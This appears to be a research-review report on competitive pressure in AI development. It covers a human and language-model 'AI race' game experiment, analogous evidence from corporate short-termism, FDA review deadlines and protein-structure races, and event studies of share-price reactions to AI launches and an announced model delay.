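Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, even though at 90% a pair that always chose Unsafe could expect to earn about a ninth as much as a pair that always chose Safe.

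The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from the 60% group in a simple comparison. But they recruited the 10% group later and from a different mix of countries. 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer significant.

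They then searched the data for other patterns, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Results from a search of this kind are weaker evidence than a prediction that comes true, because with enough patterns to choose from, some will appear by chance. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Its coefficient was 0.607 in a logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor changes the odds of a choice. To turn the coefficient into a ratio of odds, one raises *e* to that power:

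*e*^0.607 ≈ 1.83.

Among players whose own last move was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.83 times as high after the rival played Unsafe as after the rival played Safe. A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe move, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 73%. Among players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the ratio was about 2.7, but the evidence that the two ratios differ is weak.

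The effect is smaller in another of their regressions, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that regression, the rival's move multiplies the odds by only 1.33, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Some pairs probably play Unsafe more often throughout, which makes the two players' choices look alike even if neither is reacting to the other.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead was instead associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Across all histories, position had no clear effect.

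A more basic limitation is that every participant had a rival. To show that competition makes people act less safely, the experiment would have needed some participants to develop their technology alone or compete for a smaller prize. Fernández Domingos and Han's data are consistent with their recommendation to reduce competition, but they acknowledge that they held competition constant, so the experiment did not test whether reducing it would make people act more safely.

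### A model of players who copy success

To explain the results, they simulated a population of 100 players with four possible strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after opening with either Safe or Unsafe. Now and then a player compares its strategy with another's and may switch. If the other strategy earns *d* units more, the player adopts it with probability

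1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)),

where *β* sets how strongly earnings matter. With *β* = 2, players almost always switch to the better strategy. Always Unsafe then dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, opening with Unsafe and copying at 60%, and opening with Safe and copying at 90%.

This version predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost none at 90%, which is very different from what people did. In the best fit, *β* = 0.01, which means that players adopt a strategy that earns 50 units more 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fitted model probably comes close to the data because its players barely respond to earnings, so the fit is weak evidence for any particular account of the players' reasoning.

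The simulation is more useful for showing that, oddly, the safest place to finish in this game is second. At 90%, a player who opens with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind to the end, and so never risks a setback. In most formal models of AI races, a disaster harms every competitor, including the runner-up.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. The title calls them frontier models, but four of the seven are small, cheap versions.

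Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human average of 56%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also differed in how they reacted to risk:

| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
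| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at 10% and almost never at 90%. Its choices were close to the best strategy given the payoffs, and much closer than people's.

Players with similar averages can behave very differently. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last move supplied 48% of the program's predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was nearly human. People also varied more among themselves. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven patterns and found all eleven among people, while every Claude Opus 5 race fell into one of two.

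This would matter if executives asked such models whether to match a rival's launch. The advice could depend heavily on which model they asked, and two labs that consulted the same one might react in the same way at the same time, even if their executives would have reacted differently on their own. The advice could also depend on how executives described themselves. When the prompt assigned the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk, moving from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no correlation with Unsafe play (−0.015). Executives who described themselves as bold might therefore get bold advice only because the model was following that description.

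A model may also make sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round changes the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. They did not report the same test for the seven models in their main comparison, and stronger models may well do better. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, also reports systematic differences between models and people and urges caution about using models as stand-ins for people.

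The differences between model families may extend beyond this game. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini models were more likely than OpenAI's to betray a partner in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. But a model's family alone doesn't predict its behavior well, since OpenAI's two small models were 37 points apart in the AI race.

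Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using only those two models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also reduces what Safe players earn. In each round the players divide four units in proportion to their speed, and each Safe player then pays one unit. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns one unit in a two-player race, earns nothing in a four-player race, and loses 0.2 units in a five-player race. These races therefore cannot test what the formal models predict about the number of labs, because any effect of having more rivals is mixed with the effect of lower earnings for Safe players.

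GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With a prompt describing a bolder executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. Pham and colleagues point out that a player who often chooses Unsafe is likely to get ahead, so leaders can look reckless even if leading has no effect on them. This problem also affects the human data.

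### From a £2 prize to a company

Participants in the human experiment competed for a prize worth £2 and could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. People might take more care, or compete harder, with a career at stake. Weightlifting offers some evidence, because lifters must announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight is a bigger gamble. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and at world and European championships. Athletes in sixth place announced 1.8 kg more than when they were leading, which is half the usual increase between rounds. Athletes further down the ranking were more cautious, and those below 17th place took no more risk than a leader. Falling behind can therefore encourage risk when the rewards are large, but mainly among those who still have a chance of catching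 up.

Experiments on patent races, in which players buy speed with money, suggest the opposite. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people choose an effort of 0, 1 or 2 in each round. In the longer races, tied players averaged 1.65, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, found that stronger competition raised research spending by tied firms and lowered it among firms that were behind. Only Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers, as long as the followers were not far behind.

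The difference probably comes from whether players have to pay for speed. A follower who does can save money by giving up. In the AI race game, speed earns extra money and a loser faces no setback, so a follower has little reason to slow down. Frontier labs can speed up both by buying computing power and by shortening their tests. A lab just behind the leader might cut its testing, while one much further back might cut its spending. Neither kind of experiment allows for both responses.

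A setback in the game also ruins only the company that took the risk. This could bias the results in either direction. If the harm were shared, a selfish player would have less reason to be careful, as in Gan's model, but one who cares about other people would have more. Participants also saw their exact risk and their rival's last move on screen, whereas no lab knows its own risk so precisely or sees a rival's work so quickly.

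Role-play can add detail to the setting. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe several years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants act as leaders of AI companies and governments. They doubt that confident players portray their roles accurately. Even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

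Finally, each participant in the AI race experiment decided alone and kept all the earnings, so the results, like the formal models, cannot separate the roles of investors, researchers and executives. Experiments with financial professionals come closer. In *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) had 965 professionals invest, most of them with real clients' money. Those who lagged behind their peers took more risk with that money when their own pay depended on the results, but not when their pay was flat. In their companion study, *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2018), lagging professionals took more risk even when the ranking did not affect their pay, while students did so only when it did. Experiments with volunteers recruited online may therefore understate how strongly people in a competitive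 profession react to a rival. If the result on pay carries over to AI, executives and researchers who hold shares in their lab would be more inclined to take risks when it is behind than those who draw only a salary.

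## How investor pressure, deadlines and priority races affect quality in other fields

Researchers have measured the effects of similar pressures over years in companies, drug regulation and university laboratories. A few separated one pressure from the rest, which is very hard to do for an AI lab. The results apply to AI only where the setting resembles a frontier lab, and most of these settings do so only in some respects.

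### Shareholders and the next quarter

Economists speak of short-termism when managers give up long-term value to improve results that investors will see soon. This can happen even if the investors are perfectly sensible. Suppose a manager can spend $10 million this year on a project that will be worth $13 million. Investors see the lower profit but not the project. For all they know the business is weakening, so the company's market value falls by $20 million until the project pays off. If the manager gives a weight of *w* to today's share price and 1 − *w* to the company's eventual value, the project is worth doing only when

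3(1 − *w*) > 20*w*, that is, when *w* is below about 13%.

A manager who cares more than that about today's price will skip a project that would have made the shareholders richer.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 finance executives and found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. Most thought this was the right choice, because the share price can fall sharply when a company misses its profit target by a cent or two. Investors assume that almost any firm can find an extra cent, so one that can't must be hiding a problem. Once every firm gives up a little value to hit its target, a firm that refuses looks worse than it is. Rajgopal said in *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, published by Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that finance chiefs dislike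 this system but risk their jobs if they don't go along with it.

About one in ten of the executives approached took part, and about a third of those who did filled in the form at a conference. Graham and his co-authors acknowledge that a survey measures beliefs rather than actions, and that executives may repeat what they learned at business school. The 78% also describes what executives are willing to do, and the sacrifices they had in mind were small or moderate. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a later survey of 169 finance chiefs, put the share of firms that manage their earnings at about 20%. The two questions differ, but 78% is probably far too high for the share of firms that damage themselves in a given year.

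Pressure for quarterly earnings could slow an AI lab's pace and reduce its safety investment at the same time. A lab that needed to raise this quarter's profit could cut safety research, but it would save much more by shrinking its next training run. Investors who value a lab mainly for its future models would punish a smaller training run, however, and they may watch for a late launch more closely than for a missed profit target. The survey supports the idea that executives act on what they expect investors to think, but it isn't evidence of what AI investors want.

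### Listed and private companies

If stock markets make managers short-sighted, listed companies should invest less than similar private ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2015) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* by matching listed US firms with private firms that were similar in the data. According to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, the private-company data contained around 300,000 annual observations of firms between 2001 and 2011. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less when investment opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. This is useful evidence of short-sightedness, because a general difference between listed and private firms would not obviously produce that pattern.

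Companies choose whether to list, and many do so after their fastest growth is over. An earlier draft, quoted in the blog post *Investment* (2014), estimated that such differences in life cycle explain at most a third of the gap in investment. Other differences that the matching could not observe could also contribute. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used US corporate tax returns and found instead that listed firms invested more than comparable private ones, particularly in research and development. Since two careful comparisons produced opposite results, it would be unwise to assume that listing makes a company invest less.

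Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Ljungqvist (2010) explains in *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?* that separating owners from managers may lead to too little investment or to too much, because managers also like to build empires. An executive who overinvests in order to run the company that builds the most powerful AI is at least as easy to imagine as one who spends too little on data centres.

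Asker and his colleagues also assumed that the private firms in their study faced less short-term pressure because a few people owned most of the shares. That description fits a family manufacturer but not OpenAI, a private company that must keep raising very large sums from outside investors. The contrast between listed and private firms may therefore be much weaker among frontier labs than in the study.

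### What changes after a listing

Comparing a company before and after its listing can mislead, because a firm may go public just when its best ideas are ready. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared firms that had all filed to go public, some of which then withdrew and stayed private. Withdrawal isn't random, so he used changes in the technology-heavy NASDAQ index in the weeks after each filing, since firms were more likely to withdraw when it fell. A few bad weeks on the market should have little effect on a company's inventions years later, except by keeping the company private.

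Invented numbers can show how the method works. Suppose 85% of firms go public when the index rises after they file, and 70% when it falls. Suppose also that firms that filed before a rise later produce patents with 6% fewer citations on average than firms that filed before a fall. The market's movement changed whether a firm went public for only 15 firms in every 100, so those 15 must account for the whole difference. The estimated effect of going public on them is 6/15, or 40% fewer citations.

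Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) reports that the average quality of companies' patents, measured by citations, fell by about 40% in the five years after they went public, while companies that stayed private continued as before. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), an earlier draft of the research, put the decline at 50%.

Almost a third of the offerings that companies abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. If the crash also affected innovation in other ways, for example by making it harder for firms to raise money privately, the estimated effect of listing could include some of those effects. The estimate is also for firms whose plans to list depended on how the market moved over a few weeks, so it may not hold for an AI lab that is determined to list whatever the market does.

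Skilled inventors left after their firms listed, and those who stayed became less productive. Third Way, a US think tank, puts the fall in quality among inventors who stayed at 48%. But listed firms also hired new people and bought innovations from outside, which made up for part of the loss. Because the staff changed along with the shareholders, it is harder to use a listing as a test of investors' influence. A decline in quality could come from shareholders' demands or from the loss of talented inventors, who may no longer have had a reason to stay once they could sell their shares.

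*Going Public* (2015) predicts that listed firms will produce more innovations but take fewer risks with them. If that held for AI, a newly listed lab might release modest upgrades more often without advancing capabilities any faster. However, patent citations don't measure product safety, and none of these shareholder studies measures harm to customers.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

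Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines it negotiated with the drug industry. It aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. Among the near-deadline drugs, 14% later received a serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 3% of the others. The near-deadline approvals included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

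The FDA disputed the data, so Carpenter rechecked them and released a 151-page memo with the raw figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted his team had omitted four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well. The revised analysis still found more problems with drugs approved shortly before the deadline, though the rate among the 226 other drugs rose from 3% to 5%. That change alone would reduce the ratio between the two groups' rates from nearly five to under three. Because the increase represents only four or five drugs, the size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

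Haste is the more likely explanation for the safety problems in drugs approved as the deadline approached, but another cannot be ruled out. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. If that were the cause, many of the hardest cases should also be among the drugs the FDA decided after the deadline, yet drugs that received additional time and scrutiny had fewer safety problems.

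The FDA replied that it never approves a drug before it is ready. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, told CTV News that the agency could always deny approval if it had any question about safety. Deadlines could do more damage at an AI lab than at the FDA. FDA reviewers work for an agency that is separate from the drug company and has the legal power to refuse approval, while a lab's safety testers work for the company that wants to launch and can stop a release only if its executives agree or have given them that power.

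The effects of deadlines may also be harder to study in AI development. The FDA knows its deadline months ahead, whereas a rival's launch may shorten a lab's schedule without warning, and outsiders rarely learn the original date. The closest match to the FDA's deadline is a test with a fixed length, such as the 24 hours Anthropic allowed for reviewing Mythos Preview before wide internal use. A minimum wait, such as the 14 days Anthropic promised in November, differs because nobody has to reach a decision when it ends. The drug study is evidence about decision deadlines, and gives no reason to think that minimum waits do harm.

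### Racing to publish a protein

The reward for being first in science is mostly credit, which makes academic races a useful comparison for AI, whose leading companies grew out of research. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it submitted the finished structure. It also scores every structure on its precision and its fit to the data, which gives the field a more objective measure of careful work than most others have.

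Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would seem to scientists before anyone had solved it, using facts such as the organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. They compared proteins near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The important proteins were about 60% more likely to end up in a race between two teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) Individual scientists also worked faster and less well on important proteins than on obscure ones, so careless scientists choosing famous projects can't fully explain the result.

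Work on important proteins might be worse just because those proteins are harder to solve. To test this, Hill and Stein used the structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with mapping as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals and care less about being first. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of their work should drop as much on important proteins as everyone else's does.

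| Change from less to more important proteins | University and company labs | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from experiment to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

The genomics groups, which were under less pressure, took slightly longer over important proteins, and the quality of their work fell by much less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the genomics groups may also compete a little.

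A simpler comparison gives a much weaker result. Structures that were actually in a late race reached the archive about five months sooner than others, but their quality was only 0.018 standard deviations lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that this measure is too noisy, because scientists respond to the races they fear and the archive shows only those in which both teams finished. They therefore used whether a protein is human as an indirect measure of competition, since human proteins attract more rivals. The extra competition around human proteins was associated with a fall in quality of about 0.2 standard deviations. This method works only if human proteins differ in no other way that affects quality, which is debatable because scientists might reasonably publish a rough structure early when doctors could already use it.

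A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning the competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those expecting a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Yet their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, or they may be able to work faster without giving up much care. Results from more than 8,000 researchers in several other fields were broadly similar.

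Later teams closed about three quarters of the gap in quality by solving the same proteins again. The first improvement took them 3.1 years on average, and they usually started from scratch. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI lab can often correct a released model faster, for instance by adding a filter. But if it has published the model's weights, it cannot fix the copies other people already have, and it cannot undo harm the model has already done.

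Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid these races. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, the first hard step in working out its structure, other teams usually left that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained. Frontier AI labs are few enough that a similar custom is imaginable, but they are all building much the same product, and no lab could claim general-purpose AI for itself.

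### What scientists lose by coming second

How much a scientist should hurry depends on how much credit they would lose by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in 1,611 races in which both teams had already submitted their structures when the first team's result came out. Being "scooped", or beaten to publication, reduced the second team's citations by 21%, but that team still received 44% of the two papers' combined total.

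The 822 scientists surveyed expected much worse, estimating the loss at 59% on average. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, when the real figure was 3%. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

The model in *Race to the Bottom* shows how much a mistaken belief could matter. Two scientists who can't see each other's progress must each decide how long to work. Let *m* be that time and *Q*(*m*) the quality it produces. Let *g* be the chance that a rival is working on the same project, Δ the largest possible gap between their starting dates, *L* the share of credit that the loser forgoes, and *r* the discount rate. In equilibrium, both stop when

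*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *gL*/[Δ(2 − *gL*)].

The left side is the percentage gain in quality from a little more work. The right side is the downside of waiting, including the danger of losing the race. The next example uses the same quality curve and discount rate as the example for Qi's model of release dates, and assumes that a rival certainly exists and started at most six months before or after the scientist.

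| Expected cost of coming second | Time spent | Quality, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.4 years | 91% |
| 21% of the credit, as measured | 1.4 years | 75% |
| 59% of the credit, as scientists believe | 0.7 years | 52% |
| All of the credit | 0.4 years | 32% |

In this example, the exaggerated fear halves the time that scientists spend, although the actual rewards haven't changed. Something similar could happen at an AI lab whose executives overestimate what a rival's lead is worth. Gan had to assume a value for that lead because nobody had measured it. If executives do overestimate the lead, better information might slow the labs without any new rule. But commercial customers may be harder to win back than citations, so the fear could be justified.

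Scientists have some reason to worry about losing a race, because the damage extends beyond one paper. Those who lost received 20% fewer citations to their future work, and the loss was 34% for novices compared with 16% for veterans. Credit also depended on reputation. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, it received 65% of their combined citations, but an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%. If AI customers behave in the same way, coming second will hurt an established company less than a newcomer. Some journals have tried to reduce the pressure by promising to treat scooped papers like new ones, but nobody has similar control over how customers divide their spending between AI labs.

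## How share prices and investors have reacted to AI launches, setbacks and pauses

Share prices roughly indicate how much investors think an AI lab loses by falling behind a competitor. If investors expect customers to leave for good, the lab's share price should drop as soon as it falls behind. But it is hard to tell which news investors were reacting to. Managers have reason to care about the share price even when shareholders have little voting power, because it affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' shares are worth.

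### How an event study works

Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% on February 8, 2023, cutting the company's value by about $100 billion. Two days earlier, Google had announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement included a false answer from Bard, that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Journalists pointed out the mistake on the day the shares fell.

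An event study begins with an estimate of what the shares would have done without the news:

expected return = *α* + *β* × market return.

Here *α* is the share's average daily drift and *β* measures how strongly it usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from past prices. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025), for instance, uses 250 days of prices. It also estimates the expected return in two other ways, using the share's own average return and a five-factor model. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one.

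*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) uses a simpler version that just subtracts the market's return, as if *α* were 0 and *β* were 1. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 1.1% on the day of Alphabet's fall, so

abnormal return = −7.7% − (−1.1%) = −6.6%.

Alphabet had been worth about $1.3 trillion. If it had fallen only as much as the market, it would have lost $14 billion, so the other $86 billion of its loss was abnormal. If Alphabet usually moved 1.2 times as far as the market, the abnormal loss would be about $83 billion, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

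However, the calculation doesn't separate the effect of Google's mistake from that of two other events. Microsoft had presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology the day before, and Google held its own AI event in Paris on the day of the fall, so the $86 billion includes the reaction to all three. Investors gave Google a reason to test for longer if they were reacting to the mistake, but a reason to hurry if they were reacting to its trailing Microsoft.

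Averaging over many events reduces the effect of unrelated news, which is about as likely to raise a share price as to lower it. If a share's abnormal return on a single day typically differs from zero by 2%, the average over 16 separate days typically differs by only 2%/√16, or 0.5%.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company up to then. DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public one, after reporting a very low training cost for the model R1 was built on. Investors feared that labs would need fewer chips.

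But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on January 20, and Nvidia's shares rose over the next three trading days. OpenAI and its partners also announced a plan that week to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. An event study would therefore find a gain if it were dated to the release, and a huge loss if it were dated to the later headlines. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* assigns any document filed after the market closes to the next trading day. That is sensible, but such rules don't help when investors take a week to notice a release.

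Nvidia's fall is also poor evidence of how investors treat labs that fall behind. Alphabet and Meta both train their own models, but Alphabet's shares fell about 4% that day while Meta's rose nearly 2%. A cheaper way to train a model threatens a lab's lead but also cuts its costs.

### Anthropic's rise on November 30, 2026

Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days when Amodei announced the delay to its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, first reported it at 9:07 a.m., 23 minutes before the market opened. The 7% rise that Nolan reported came in early trading, and the shares closed up 15.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). The gain took the share price to $106.45 and added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to 정 (2026) in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시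 동반 상승*, published by the Korean outlet iNews24.

| | Alphabet, February 8, 2023 | Nvidia, January 27, 2025 | Anthropic, November 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | −7.7% | −17.0% | +15.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.1% | −1.5% | +0.7% |
| Difference | −6.6% | −15.5% | +15.2% |
| Main news | Bard's error | DeepSeek's cheap models | Delay of the next model |
| Other news | Microsoft's new Bing, Google's Paris event | Little that day, but R1 was a week old | Encryption rumours, rebound in AI shares |

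The Nasdaq Composite, which includes more technology companies, rose 1.45%. Measured against that index, Anthropic's abnormal gain was 14.4%, or roughly $177 billion. The shares had only five earlier daily price changes, too few to estimate *β* properly.

Even the Nasdaq may be too broad a comparison, since AI shares were recovering from a sell-off. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) put Anthropic's gain at 11% that afternoon, when CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up almost 9%. The difference was only about two percentage points. But comparing Anthropic with CoreWeave may be too strict a test, because good news for AI labs is also good for their suppliers.

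In the previous session, on Friday, Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% while the Nasdaq rose 2.31%, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) reported. Since the stock beat the index by almost nine points before any announcement of the delay, a 14-point lead in the next session could also have had little to do with pacing.

The most obvious other reason for the rise was encryption. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributed the rise mostly to the weekend's rumours of a breakthrough. Reuters had reported that day that the company was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Shares in two computer security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, rose 10.1% and 8.3%. A delay in training an AI model gives investors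 little reason to buy those shares, so at least some traders were acting on the encryption story.

The timing also suggests this. Amodei's essay was public before trading began, yet more than half of Anthropic's gain came after the opening jump. Investors may have needed a few hours to digest a long essay, but news that arrived during the day would explain the later gain at least as well.

The rumour alone does not seem to explain the rise in the shares. Anthropic published its results on Monday evening, and they were much less alarming than the rumours. Yet the shares were still holding their gains on Tuesday morning, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (2026). On Thursday they reached a record $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).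 Investors may have been impressed by the real research, or by something else that week.

Anthropic's shares may have risen because investors took the delay as a sign of confidence, since a company that feared being overtaken would be unlikely to wait voluntarily. 정 reports a related view, that the safety measures had increased trust in the company, and a simpler one, that the shares looked cheap, having been below their $83 offer price the week before. If investors thought Anthropic was further ahead than they had supposed, shares in its rivals should have fallen. Alphabet rose 7.35%, but the investment bank Jefferies had just ranked its Gemini Neon model among the best, and Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, so its rise doesn't show whether investors had changed their minds about Anthropic's lead.

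Lower spending can explain very little of the $177 billion gain. Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A six-week delay would have had to save about a fifth of that to justify the gain.

Lower legal risk has a similar problem as an explanation for the rise. Suppose investors had seen a 20% chance that a disaster, and the lawsuits or government orders after it, would make the company worthless. For the delay to raise the company's value by 14% through safety alone, they would have had to lower their estimate to about 9%. Six weeks of extra security work might reduce the risk, but it is hard to believe that it would halve it.

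It is also unclear how much of the announcement was new to investors. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, the document it gave investors before the listing, that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect it from theft. That may or may not have been the same delay. On listing day, Amodei also told CNBC that a company able to drive at 200 miles an hour might choose 90 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The shares still closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Event studies measure only reactions to surprises, so a small reaction to a delay that investors already expected would not mean they thought it harmless.

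### Studies of many releases

Researchers have studied how share prices move around model releases more generally. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how closely each listed company's shares moved with growth in AI use. They then compared the most exposed companies with the least exposed.

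In the five days around a release by a leading lab, the most exposed companies did better by 1.7 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the gap fell to 0.9 points and was only weakly significant. Releases by other developers had a smaller effect. Most of the exposed companies' advantage didn't depend on launches. It averaged 0.60 points a week from 2024 to April 2026, and 0.34 points when the researchers left out the weeks with frontier releases.

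Investors therefore seem to treat a frontier launch as good news for companies that benefit from greater AI use. This doesn't show that the lab gains from launching or would lose by waiting. Borri and colleagues measured the returns of companies exposed to AI, and a release can help a lab's customers while putting pressure on the lab's own prices.

A launch can also lower other companies' share prices. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shares in the financial data company FactSet fell 9.1% and shares in the credit-rating agency Moody's fell 3.3%, according to Parameter (2026). These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) makes that adjustment for news about Anthropic later the same month, and finds the sharpest losses among companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. Trading in service vendors roughly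 doubled (an abnormal log volume of 0.73, and *e*^0.73 ≈ 2.1), but trading in the control group of less affected companies doubled too. That is a good reason to treat the results as exploratory, as the paper does.

Frequent launches create another difficulty because the windows studied around each release overlap. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which studies US government bond yields around model releases, estimates the effects of all the releases in one regression, so that a day near two launches isn't simply counted twice. That works for launches because there are many of them. Announced safety delays are much rarer, and none of these studies measures how a lab's own shares respond to one.

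### What investors said about delays

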